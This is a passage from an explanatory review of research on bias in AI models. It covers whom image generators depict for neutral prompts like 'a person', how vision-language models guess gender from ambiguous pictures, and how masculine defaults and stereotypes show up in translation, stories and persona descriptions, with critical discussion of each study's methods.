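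White faces also became lighter, though they should have changed little if the generator were only moving each face toward a typical white American. Some of the lightening may come from the generator itself, which was trained on paintings, or from a general tendency to brighten pictures. Running the same portraits with "a person" and with another nationality would show how much of the change is due to "American".

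## Who appears when an image generator is asked for "a person"

CLIP can match a face to "a photo of a person" without specifying race or gender, but an image generator has to give the person an apparent age, skin tone and gender. It can leave a trait unspecified only by varying it across images, so researchers send the same request dozens or hundreds of times and look at who appears.

### "A person" in Stable Diffusion

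In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) studied Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their base prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person". Other prompts replaced "person" with "man", "woman" or "person of nonbinary gender", added one of six continents or 27 countries, or did both. They generated 50 images for each of the 136 prompts.

They embedded every image with CLIP, paired each of the 50 "person" images with each of the 50 images for another prompt, and averaged the 2,500 cosine similarities. They used this measure instead of counting men and women to avoid assigning genders to faces.

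| Images compared with "a person" | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| "a man" | 0.64 |
| "a woman" | 0.59 |
| "a person of nonbinary gender" | 0.41 |
| "a person from the USA" | 0.77 |
| "a person from Europe" | 0.71 |
| "a person from Ethiopia" | 0.34 |
| "a person from Papua New Guinea" | 0.31 |

The gap between "man" and "woman" is hard to translate into a number of people. Suppose a share q of the "person" images look like the images for "man" and the rest look like the images for "woman". If two images of the same gender have an average similarity of s, and two images of different genders have d, then

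similarity to "man" − similarity to "woman" = (2q − 1)(s − d)

The observed gap of 0.05 would mean that 75% of the people were men if s − d were 0.1, and 62.5% if it were 0.2. The formula also assumes that the images of men resemble each other as much as the images of women do. If the images of men were more alike, "man" would score higher even with equal numbers of men and women. In a few countries, "a person" was closer to "a woman" than to "a man". For example, "a person from Egypt" scored 0.61 with "a woman from Egypt" and 0.44 with "a man from Egypt".

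The differences between countries are much larger, and when Ghosh and Caliskan looked at the pictures, they saw light-skinned faces for "a person". Still, a named group's score depends on how the model draws that group as well as how it draws "a person". The similarity would also fall if Stable Diffusion drew every Papua New Guinean in traditional dress. The same caution applies to the low score for nonbinary people.

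Defaults also appeared within continents. Images of "a person from Oceania" closely matched images of people from Australia (0.77) and New Zealand (0.74), but not those of people from Papua New Guinea (0.31).

Ghosh and Caliskan noticed by accident that Stable Diffusion's safety filter kept replacing images of women from certain countries with black squares, so they ran an automatic detector of sexualized images on the rest. The average score was 0.77 for women from Venezuela, 0.73 for Colombia, 0.62 for Mexico, 0.32 for the United States and 0.16 for the United Kingdom, compared with 0.04 for "a man". Ethiopia (0.14) and Japan (0.13) scored below the United Kingdom, so the pattern doesn't cover women of color in general. The exact values are also doubtful, because the detector's probabilities for its five categories should add up to 1 for each image, yet the "sexy" and "neutral" averages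 for Colombia alone add up to 1.24. The pattern is a stereotype rather than a default because it is an association with named groups.

### Opposite genders, same race

Counting the people in generated images gives a clearer answer than comparing embeddings. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested the January 2026 versions of two commercial products, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Balestri ran four prompts 400 times each on both products, adding the word "photorealistic" and leaving every setting except resolution at its default. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, then classified the 3,200 faces by apparent gender, race and age.

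| Prompt | Men, GPT | Men, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

GPT mostly produced men (70.6%), while Gemini almost always produced women. The pooled figure of 61.5% women describes neither product. GPT's figure also depends on which wordings Balestri chose, and would be 85% without "someone".

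Balestri concludes that wording made a negligible difference in Gemini. The difference in percentage points was smaller than in GPT, but the four prompts rank in the same order in both columns. The odds of getting a man were about 330 times as high for "a human being" as for "someone" in GPT, and about 30 times as high in Gemini. Perhaps the phrases carry similar associations in both products and each product adds its own strong gender bias, but four prompts are too few to be sure.

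DeepFace classified 96.9% of the people in GPT's images and 95.9% of those in Gemini's as white. It classified 38 people in GPT's images as Black and 6 as Asian, and nobody in Gemini's 1,600 images as either.

Gauri Sood, a Harvard undergraduate, independently found the same split. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* describes a study in which Sood and colleagues asked GPT-Image-1, the predecessor of GPT Image 1.5, for a realistic image of a human 100 times. Nearly every image showed a white man in his thirties with dark hair and dark eyes. Harvard College's *Thesis Investigates AI-Image Bias* reports that Sood later found that Nano Banana defaulted just as consistently to a young white woman. When Sood specified one trait, such as gender, the others stayed at their defaults.

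The two studies differ on one detail. GPT-Image-1 still produced a white man for "somebody", whereas GPT Image 1.5 mostly produced women for "someone". Either the change of version or the change of word could explain this.

So image generators that default to white people do not all default to men. Evidence on people's mental images is also mixed. The cross-cultural study described earlier found that people imagine a generic face as more like a woman's, while *A consistent but highly varied androcentric bias* (2026) reports that pictures of "typical" faces lean toward men.

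### How far to trust the labels

All of Balestri's figures for gender and race rely on DeepFace, which makes many mistakes. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 40,000 generated faces whose prompts had specified gender and race. DeepFace got gender right for 81% and race for 76% to 80%, depending on the number of race categories.

Errors at that rate, spread evenly over men and women, couldn't produce Balestri's results. A classifier that mislabels 19% of each gender would label at most 81% of faces as women, even if all of them were women. Balestri's classifier labeled 99.5% of faces as women for one Gemini prompt and 99.2% as men for one GPT prompt, so it probably made far fewer gender errors on these images. The small majority of men for "a person" in GPT is less certain than these extreme results.

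The racial labels require more caution because errors could consistently favor "white". Wei and colleagues also had 19 people label faces. These labelers recognized white, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. It is therefore safer to conclude that Balestri's images contain very few Black or Asian people than that 96% of them show white people.

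Balestri's measurements of skin tone support the same conclusion. The software evened out the contrast, corrected for colored light, masked the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, and matched the dominant color of the remaining skin to published scales. One of these, the Fitzpatrick scale, has six types from very pale to very dark. For "a person", 94% of GPT's faces fell into the two lightest types, compared with 28% of Gemini's. Another 71% of Gemini's were type III or IV, which are medium tones. Yet DeepFace must have classified at least 84% of those 400 Gemini faces as white, since it found only 65 people of any other race in all of Gemini's images. Some viewers would probably call many of Gemini's women white, while others would call them Latina or Middle Eastern.

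Make-up and lighting complicate the comparison. Balestri noticed that women often had blush and warm contouring on their cheeks, which are part of the measured area, while men more often appeared in flatter or cooler light. The correction for colored light can also introduce errors, because it treats the brightest background pixels as white. A cream wall behind someone would therefore change the measured color of the face.

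Across both models, women had darker measured skin than men, which Balestri attributes to make-up. But the averages for individual GPT prompts don't show this pattern. On the Monk scale, where 1 is lightest and 10 is darkest, the lightest average (3.42) was for "someone", which produced mostly women, and the darkest (3.85) was for "an individual", which produced 92% men. Pooling the two models would still create the pattern, because Gemini's people have darker skin and nearly all of them are women. Make-up and lighting may explain some of the difference in skin tone between the models, but these data can't show how much.

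### Eight open models

Results from two companies are weak evidence about image generators in general. Wei and colleagues gave the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing" to eight openly available models, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones, and kept 1,000 faces from each. They used a different classifier, FairFace, which identified gender correctly in 99% of generated test images and race in 88%. The last column below combines their published counts for the four models that produced enough images of Black people for a comparison.

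| Model | Women | Black people | Women among the Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 36.0% | 8.8% | 23% |
| Proteus | 3.0% | 0.9% | |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 17.2% | 13.9% | 4% |
| SANA | 95.1% | 0.0% | |
| Hunyuan | 82.2% | 0.1% | |
| Qwen | 12.7% | 20.1% | 9% |
| Kolors | 46.2% | 0.3% | |
| Wan2.1 | 47.2% | 20.0% | 32% |

Four models mostly produced men, two mostly produced women, and two were close to balanced. Defaulting to white people was more common but not universal. Proteus, SANA and Kolors produced white people more than 80% of the time, although Kolors comes from a Chinese developer. About 90% of the people Hunyuan produced were Asian. Across all eight models, 49% of the faces were white, compared with roughly 11% of the world's population by the researchers' estimate.

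Youth was the most consistent default. In six of the eight models, more than 80% of the people looked between 20 and 39. Old people made up 0.5% of all faces, and none of the 8,000 images showed an old Black woman. People also looked young in the images from the two products Balestri tested, with average apparent ages of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

The last column of the table shows that, in all four models, women make up a smaller share of the Black people than of people overall. Separate counts of gender and race would not reveal this. The difference is large in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where only 6 of 139 Black people were women, but small enough in Qwen that it could be due to chance. The pattern resembles the finding from psychology that "Black people" brings Black men to mind first, although the prompt here did not mention race.

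### The same request in another language

Kolors's gender balance in the table depends on the prompt being in English. When Wei and colleagues translated the prompt into Chinese, without adding any indication of gender, the share of women fell from 46.2% to 0.3%, the strongest male default of any model in the study. An audit only in English would have missed it. The other three Chinese models showed no such drop. Perhaps Chinese captions in Kolors's training data pair neutral words for people with pictures of men, or perhaps its developers balanced the output only for English.

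In some languages, a neutral prompt is hard to write. In French, *une personne* is grammatically feminine and *un individu* is masculine, although both can refer to anyone. *Beyond Content* (2025) put masculine and feminine nouns into prompts that gave no other sign of gender, and found that grammatical gender changed who appeared in the images. A French version of Balestri's test would therefore mix the model's default for people with its response to the grammatical gender of each noun.

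### Why the results are so uniform

Mahzarin Banaji, who supervised Sood's work, argues that training data can't explain the uniformity. According to the Association for Psychological Science, she reasons that the word "human" must appear in the data with people of every kind, so the narrowing must happen later, when the model generates an image.

The argument is partly right, but data that includes all kinds of people can still be lopsided, and a generator can exaggerate the imbalance. In LAION-400M, white people were over half of those to whom Girrbach and colleagues could assign a race. A generator that favors typical images behaves roughly as though it raised each group's share to a power and then rescaled the shares to add up to 100%. If five groups had shares of 56%, 14%, 10%, 10% and 10%, squaring would raise the largest share to 86%, and cubing would raise it to 97%, about what Balestri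 found. Many generators have a setting that reduces variety to match the prompt more closely, which can have a similar effect. OpenAI and Google don't disclose enough about their data for outsiders to test this explanation on their products.

One of Sood's experiments supports the idea that a generator can have learned more variety than it normally shows. Harvard College reports that the generated people became much more diverse when Sood adapted a technique called verbalized sampling. The original technique is to ask a model for several possible answers, each with a probability, instead of just one.

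Exaggeration alone can't explain why Gemini produces so many women, because cubing the shares of men and women in LAION gives 63% men. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an earlier male bias, but offers no direct evidence, and a developer trying to diversify the output would presumably have changed race as well. Gemini may instead have learned from different pictures, such as fashion and beauty photography, which would supply many portraits of young women in make-up.

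OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o image generation, the first version of the same line of products, look less extreme. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that 79% of individuals were male and 67% were white, compared with 86% and 90% for the older DALL·E 3, which added details of gender and race to some prompts. But the test prompts included "a doctor" and "a happy person", so these figures don't measure the default for "a person". Mood words alone can change who appears. In the eight open models, adding "happy" raised the share of Black people from 8% to 19%, and adding "angry" raised the share of men from 58% to 95%.

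Individual prompts were also more predictable than the averages suggest. OpenAI measured variety by entropy, which is 0 when every image shows the same gender and 1 when two genders are equally common. A prompt that gave 79% men would score 0.74, but the reported score was 0.27, presumably because most prompts gave nearly all men or nearly all women. When OpenAI repeated each prompt 20 times, 54% of the prompts produced only one gender.

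OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which cover its newer image models, give detailed results on blocking prohibited images but no figures on who appears when the prompt doesn't describe the person.

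## What models assume when gender is not shown or stated

A model that answers in text, unlike an image generator, can often leave gender open by writing "the person" or "they". Researchers find out what such a model assumes by making it guess or by giving it a task that calls for a gender, such as translating into Spanish.

### Guessing from a picture

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, pressed four open vision-language models to guess the gender of people in pictures that didn't show it. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to make over 800 pictures of people at work in 15 occupations, with faces missing or hidden. A human annotator then removed every picture with a visible sign of gender before the models saw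 them.

When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, mentioned it in about a quarter of its descriptions, and described the person as a man roughly six times as often as a woman. It described 57% of the cleaners as men and none as women.

The researchers then asked each model to guess, in one word, whether the person was male or female. The table gives the percentage of "male" guesses for ten of the occupations.

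| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Librarian | 85% | 63% | 52% | 78% | 77% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
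| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Make-up artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

The models guessed "female" more often than "male" for only three occupations: make-up artists in all four models, nurses in every model but LLaVA, and preschool teachers in the two Qwen models. Averaged over all 15 occupations, the models guessed "male" for 76% to 88% of the pictures, while men hold 42% of these jobs on average. The models therefore have both stereotypes, such as linking firefighters with men and make-up artists with women, and a male default that raises the share of "male" guesses for most occupations.

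Some of the models' tilt toward "male" may come from the pictures. All four models guessed "female" more often for pilots than for hairdressers, which neither a stereotype nor a male default would explain. An annotator who removes every figure with long hair or a skirt may be left with figures that look like men. People rated the supposedly neutral grey silhouettes on social media as more male than neutral, so they might well guess "male" for many of these pictures too. Human guesses for the same pictures would show how much more often the models guess "male" than people do. Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated the test on real photographs of construction workers and nurses, with similar results, but they used only ten photographs per group, and some of the people in the nurse group were doctors.

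The researchers also prompted Qwen2-VL to list the visible cues before guessing the person's gender. For one florist, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, added that the job isn't specific to either gender, and guessed "male". The researchers interpret this as the male default overriding a stereotype the model had just stated, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

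### Gender signals between the layers

Marin-Llobet and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that answers "male" also represents the picture as male internally. A vision-language model turns a picture into visual tokens, each a list of numbers for one patch of the image. The tokens pass through the same layers as the words of the question, and each layer changes the numbers. The researchers' Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS) estimates how strongly a token leans toward words for women or words for men at a given layer.

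To calculate it, they embed two equally long lists of words, such as "mother" and "girl" or "father" and "boy", with the model's own text encoder. They take a visual token from one layer, convert it to the same space with an existing method called LatentLens, and find the k words with the highest cosine similarity to it. The score is

LALS(t, ℓ) = (1/k) × Σ gᵢ

where t is the token, ℓ is the layer, and gᵢ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. They set k to 20, so a token with 14 female and 6 male neighbors scores (14 − 6)/20, or 0.4. The score for a whole picture is the average over the 5% of tokens that lean most strongly in either direction.

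Several checks suggest that LALS picks up gender. Ten scenes without people scored almost exactly zero. When the researchers added a man or a woman to a kitchen, the score moved in the expected direction, mainly in the patches that showed the person. Shuffling the labels on the words removed 98% of the signal. A separate classifier, trained on pictures of people whose gender was visible, agreed only moderately with LALS on the ambiguous pictures (correlation 0.52).

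The scores followed three patterns:

- Firefighters, construction workers and cleaners leaned male in the middle layers, and the models guessed "male". Most of these occupations leaned further toward male in the later layers.
- Nurses and make-up artists leaned female, most strongly about 70% to 80% of the way through the network. The lean then weakened but survived, and most of the guesses were "female".
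- Florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers leaned female in the middle layers. The lean fell sharply near the end, sometimes to the male side, and most of the guesses were "male".

No occupation leaned male internally and drew mostly "female" guesses. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the late layers act as a one-way filter that lets male signals through and suppresses female ones. But only nurses and make-up artists drew mostly "female" guesses across the four models, so only those two could have shown that combination. A simpler process, a general default toward male, would also produce all three patterns. If the late layers moved every score toward male by a similar amount, male leans would grow, strong female leans would shrink, and weak female leans would vanish or reverse.

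Clothing color changed the scores a lot. In Qwen2-VL, giving a construction worker a pink hat roughly halved the male lean, and a nurse's female lean was more than twice as strong in pink scrubs as in blue. An occupation's score therefore depends partly on the clothes that happened to appear in Gemini's images.

The researchers compared Qwen2-VL with its base version, which has no instruction tuning, to see whether that tuning had caused the late decline. The base version also showed the decline, though it was milder. This suggests that the pattern comes from pretraining and that later training strengthened it, but the researchers compared only one pair of models and looked at their internal scores, not their answers.

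When the researchers gave Qwen2-VL only the name of an occupation, the female lean of "nurse", "florist" and "librarian" grew in the late layers instead of shrinking as it did with pictures. They infer that the associations found with pictures originate in the vision encoder, the part that first processes the image. The contrast shows that the decline isn't simply a property of the word "florist". But the decline happens in layers that handle both words and pictures, so it could also depend on how those layers process visual tokens.

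### What changing the signal does to the answer

These scores are only correlations, so Marin-Llobet and colleagues also altered the signal directly. In Qwen2-VL they took the direction that runs from the average male word to the average female word, scaled it to length 1, and removed it from every visual token at layer 16:

new token = token − (token · d)d

Here d is the direction, and token · d is how far the token extends along it. The share of "female" guesses fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, from 50% to 40% for librarians and from 45% to 30% for pilots. It stayed at zero for firefighters. With 20 pictures per occupation, the change for librarians is two pictures.

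In the reverse test, the researchers added a female direction derived from pictures of visible women and men. For three occupations where the models usually guessed "male", the share of "female" guesses rose from about 22% to 100% in Qwen2-VL and reached about 97% in LLaVA. Adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect.

These tests are good evidence that gender information in the middle layers affects the answer, but they don't show where or why the female signal later fades. Adding the direction in the late layers changed nothing, but token vectors there are several times longer, so the same addition changes them proportionally less. The removal test may be better evidence about the default itself. Removing the direction erases both male and female information, yet the answers moved only toward "male", as we would expect if the model answers "male" when it has little information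 about gender.

### Whether a forced guess creates the bias

Someone who sees a faceless figure would normally say that its gender isn't visible, and three of the four models in effect gave that answer until the researchers ruled it out. A one-word answer also hides how strong a preference is, since a model that always picks the likelier word will answer "male" every time, even if "male" is only slightly more likely. The question names "male" before "female", which could favor "male". Comparing the probabilities of the two words, with the question asked in both orders, would show how strong the preference is and whether the order affects it.

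Marin-Llobet and colleagues reply that the forced guess is a controlled probe and isn't meant to represent ordinary use. In practice, they worry about systems that reuse a model's internal embeddings for image search, ranking or screening, where no one sees the polite answer. That is a reasonable argument for looking inside the model, but it doesn't justify worrying about the male default in particular. In their preliminary retrieval test, 70% to 80% of the pictures closest to the ambiguous florists and preschool teachers showed women, so a system built on these embeddings might reproduce the stereotype instead of the male default. Even that is uncertain, because the reference pictures showed women in indoor service settings and men doing physical work outdoors, and the matches may reflect those differences rather than gender.

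LLaVA's descriptions answer the objection better, since nobody asked for a gender and the model still mostly gave a male one. Descriptions that avoid "he" and "she" may also convey a gender. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) had 304 people in the United States rate 316 physical descriptions. They found that 53% of the descriptions were significantly more associated with one gender than with the others. The 16 language models they tested partly shared these associations.

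### Masculine generics in French

Some languages require writers to make the choice that Marin-Llobet and colleagues had to force. French speakers use *un étudiant* for a male student or a student whose gender is unknown, and *les étudiants* for a mixed group. Linguists call a masculine form used for unknown or mixed gender a masculine generic, similar to "lion" for a lion of either sex. Readers don't reliably take it as neutral. In a 2008 experiment by Gygax and colleagues, English speakers relied on stereotypes to judge the gender of people in a group such as "beauticians", while French and German speakers tended to assume men even for stereotypically female roles.

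Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, measured how often six language models use masculine generics when they answer everyday questions. They started with about 230,000 French instructions and responses from four datasets. To keep only instructions about people in general, they removed those that contained a name, the pronoun *qui* ("who"), or a noun for a person after a word like *mon* ("my") or *ce* ("this"). They then gave the models 10,000 instructions without a masculine generic and 4,556 with one.

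To count masculine generics in the responses, researchers compiled a dictionary of 16,652 French nouns for people and searched the responses for those with a distinct masculine form. Many of these nouns have other meanings (*facteur* can mean a mail carrier or a factor), so they used GPT-4o mini to check whether each one referred to a person in its context. Its decisions agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

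On average, 27.57% of the responses contained a masculine generic when the instruction had none, and 78.55% did when the instruction had one. Part of that rise is probably the model repeating the noun in the instruction. The 27.57% average includes many responses that don't mention people at all. Among those that do, about 69% to 76% contained a masculine generic. Inclusive forms such as *vendeur(euse)*, for a salesperson of either gender, made up less than 1% of the nouns for people in every model.

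French people also use masculine generics. In one of the two human datasets, drawn from a general collection of conversations, these appeared in significantly fewer responses than in any model's output. In the other, where Wikipedia users answered questions, the rate was similar to the models'. The comparison is rough because most of the models' instructions came from other datasets, which may cover different topics. A writer who follows the grammatical convention also doesn't necessarily have a man in mind, so these rates measure the use of a form that encourages readers to picture men, not whether the model assumes the person is a man.

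### Translation from languages without "he" and "she"

Basque has no grammatical gender, and its pronouns don't distinguish men from women. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested 15 systems on translating 1,827 Basque sentences about workers into Spanish, and 14 of them on translating the sentences into French as well. The systems included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all far larger than the vision models above.

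Every system favored masculine forms. In the Basque Country, 96.5% of housekeepers are women, yet masculine forms for "housekeeper" appeared roughly 85% of the time in Spanish, about 24 times as often as that figure would predict. "Nurse" was the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine, slightly more often than women's share of the occupation would predict.

Gender in GPT-5's Spanish translations correlated most strongly with the gender makeup of the workforce, at 0.49 across occupations, compared with 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. A default that made every occupation more masculine by the same amount wouldn't change these correlations. Spanish and French also use the masculine as a generic form, so a translator may choose *el* for a nurse of unknown gender because of grammatical convention.

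English is a better target language for this test because a translator can write "they" or rephrase. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tests translation into English from Persian, Turkish, Finnish, Estonian, Indonesian and Azerbaijani, none of which distinguishes "he" from "she". Each test sentence mentions a man and a woman, then says something about one of them without showing which. In one Finnish example, a duke and duchess are on tour and one of them likes photography. Google Translate and GPT-4 both wrote "he". Because each sentence mentions one man and one woman, researchers don't have to choose a population to compare the results with.

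In sentences where a stereotype could influence the choice of pronoun, Google Translate wrote "he" 75% of the time and "she" 19%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote "he" 60% of the time, "she" 22%, and "they" or "one" 15%. The table shows each system's ratio of "he" to "she", by subject.

| What the sentence is about | Google Translate | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Traditionally masculine things | 5.4 | 4.8 |
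| Professional success | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Physical ability | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Stereotypically feminine traits | 2.8 | 1.5 |

The male preference is present throughout, and stereotypes change its size. If the systems had only symmetrical stereotypes, "she" would be the more common pronoun in the last row. This pattern is some of the clearest evidence of a general male default in text, although both systems have changed since.

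*ConGA* (2026) reports the same tendency in two more translation models, which translated people of unstated gender as men far more often than as women. However, models don't always assume a gender. *ProText* (2026) gives examples in which GPT and Gemini models rewrote a text and left the gender unstated, for instance by calling someone who mentions a partner named Parker "an individual".

### What later training changes

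In one comparison of translation models, instruction tuning weakened the male default but did not remove it, while further pretraining on translation data made almost no difference. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in English sentences about workers and had three related models translate them into Italian. Llama 2 used masculine forms for 85.3% of the workers whose gender could be read from the translation. The figure was 85.6% for a version with further pretraining and 75.2% for that version after instruction tuning.

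In stories, later training can shift the default much further, from men to women. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write 75 story openings about a person in each of 106 occupations. They inferred gender from the main character's name. Women made up about 65% to more than 80% of the characters, depending on the model. Across the ten models, at least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations and men in only 5. GPT-2 XL, released before such training became common, wrote about men 82% of the time.

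The stereotypes remained despite this shift. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most female to most male for each model, and every ranking matched people's ratings of how male a job seems more closely than the actual gender makeup of the workforce.

GPT-2 XL is also smaller, older and trained on different text, so the contrast can't isolate the effect of later training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed a single 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data and a copy from each training stage. They asked each copy for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example responses, 2.77 times as high after training on preferences between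 responses, and 3.14 times as high after training on tasks with checkable answers. If half the workers in the base model's stories had been women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to 76%.

The base model needed a different kind of prompt, so part of the initial jump may come from the wording. But the odds kept rising across the later copies, which all got the same instructions. In a preliminary check, the base model already wrote about a higher share of women than the US workforce has in nearly all of the 84 occupations, so later training can't be the whole explanation.

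Chen and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected for an older male bias. The text used in the first stage of OLMo 3's later training contains only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and it associates most of the 15 occupations mainly with men. This gives little support to the idea that the model simply copied a surplus of women from that text. A preference for a few familiar names might contribute, since a model that nearly always names a character "Sarah" will write mostly about women.

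These results rule out a single male default for all language models, or even for all products of one company. GPT-4o's stories are mostly about women, while Balestri found that GPT Image 1.5 mostly draws men for neutral prompts. The comparison of Qwen2-VL and its base version, where later training strengthened the decline of the female signal, doesn't necessarily conflict with these results, because it concerns the processing of pictures and doesn't show what either version would write in a story.

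Newer models don't necessarily have weaker stereotypes. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examined 10,000 people invented by each of 12 models and measured how much the occupations each model gave to men differed from those it gave to women. GPT-4 and the newer GPT-5 nano tied for the smallest difference.

### The nurse and his partner

An occupational stereotype can outweigh a male default, as it did for nurses in the Basque translations and in three of the vision models. It can also outweigh an explicit cue. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a very short love story about a nurse. In some conditions, Rios-Sialer also supplied the first words for the model to continue. Three other language models judged the nurse's gender in about 200 stories per condition. The table gives their average verdicts, where 1 would mean that every judge agreed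 on every story.

| Opening words | Nurse is a man | Nurse is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| The same, plus "her partner" | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The same, plus "their partner" | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus "his partner" | 0.87 | 0.12 |

When a story opened with "the nurse and his partner", most continuations made the nurse a man, but not all did. In one, a man named Marcus has fallen in love with Sarah, who works double shifts, and the couple say their vows after years of mornings "before her 6 AM shift". The nurse has become a woman. "His" could strictly refer to some other man, so this continuation is consistent with the words of the opening but not with their obvious meaning.

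Translation systems ignore such cues much more often. Manna and colleagues tested models on pairs of sentences that differed only in "he" or "she", and counted a pair as correct only if the worker's gender was right in both translations. Llama 2 got both right in 13.1% of the pairs, and the instruction-tuned model in 36.7%. In other examples from the paper, ChatGPT used a feminine form for a housekeeper referred to as "he" and a masculine form for a farmer referred to as "she".

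The love stories can't show how much of Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to make the nurse a woman comes from the occupation. The model may favor women in stories generally, as the ten models that Chen and colleagues tested do. Running the same prompt with "a lawyer" or "a person" would separate the two explanations. The stories do show that the model associates male nurses with same-sex couples more than it does female nurses. The judges' average score for a same-sex couple was 0.20 after "his partner" and 0.01 after "her partner", although neither opening gives the partner's gender.

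## What changes when a prompt names a group

The group named in a prompt can affect whether a model describes a person as an individual or mostly as a representative of that group. When asked to imagine a white man, an early version of GPT-3.5 wrote that he worked in an office, played tennis, and was married with two kids. When asked to imagine a Black woman, it wrote that she was proud of her African heritage and was "everything that a Black woman should be".

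Both descriptions come from data that Cheng and colleagues generated for *Marked Personas* in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI has since replaced the models they tested, so their findings are historical, but other researchers still use their method.

### The method behind *Marked Personas*

Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for personas, or descriptions of imagined people, from 15 groups. The groups combined five racial or ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and white) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary person). The simplest of the six prompts was a direct request, such as "Describe an Asian woman". Others asked for a description in the first person, and one told the model to convince readers that a member of the group had written the text, without naming the group. Each model received each prompt 15 times per group, which produced 2,700 personas in total.

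The researchers decided in advance to treat white as the unmarked race and man as the unmarked gender, partly because of the earlier findings on word embeddings and CLIP. They then looked for words that were significantly more common in personas of each marked group than in those of the unmarked one.

Dividing one word count by the other doesn't work well, because a word that occurs three times in one set and never in the other has an infinite ratio. Cheng and colleagues therefore used a method that Burt Monroe and colleagues had developed in 2008 for political speech. It adds the word's count in a larger background text to both sides before comparing them. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), which applies the same method to stories about caste and religion, gives the formula as

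δ = ln[(f₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − f₁ − α)] − ln[(f₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − f₂ − α)]

f₁ and f₂ are the word's counts in the texts about the marked and unmarked groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of words in those texts. The word occurs α times in the background, which has α₀ words. Each fraction is the word's odds, or its occurrences divided by those of all other words. The background counts, called the prior, pull both odds toward the word's usual rate. In *Marked Personas*, the background consists of the other personas.

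Dividing δ by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

z = δ / √[1/(f₁ + α) + 1/(f₂ + α)]

Cheng and colleagues kept words with a z-score above 1.96. The counts in this example are invented.

| Word | Marked group (10,000 words) | Unmarked group (10,000 words) | Background (50,000 words) | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "strength" | 40 | 4 | 60 | 0.45 | 2.79 |
| "warrior" | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

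The two words have nearly the same δ, but only "strength" passes, because three occurrences of "warrior" could easily be chance.

For a combined identity such as "Black woman", a word had to pass two tests, one against all the white personas and one against all the personas of men. Cheng and colleagues intended this to find stereotypes unique to the combination, but it can also select words that aren't. Only a third of the white personas are women, so a word equally common for women of every race can pass both tests, as "her" does for all four groups of non-white women. Comparing Black women with white women and with Black men would be a stricter test.

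### Individuals and representatives

These are some of the words that distinguished each group in GPT-4's personas.

| Group | Distinguishing words |
|---|---|
| White | blue, blonde, fair, pale, freckles |
| Black | strength, resilience, pride, ancestors, coily |
| Asian | almond-shaped, petite, silky, delicate, heritage |
| Middle Eastern | headscarf, religious, traditional, modesty, desert |
| Latine | vibrant, passionate, family, salsa, rhythm |
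| Men | beard, jawline, muscular, sports, jeans |
| Women | delicate, petite, beauty, grace, curves |
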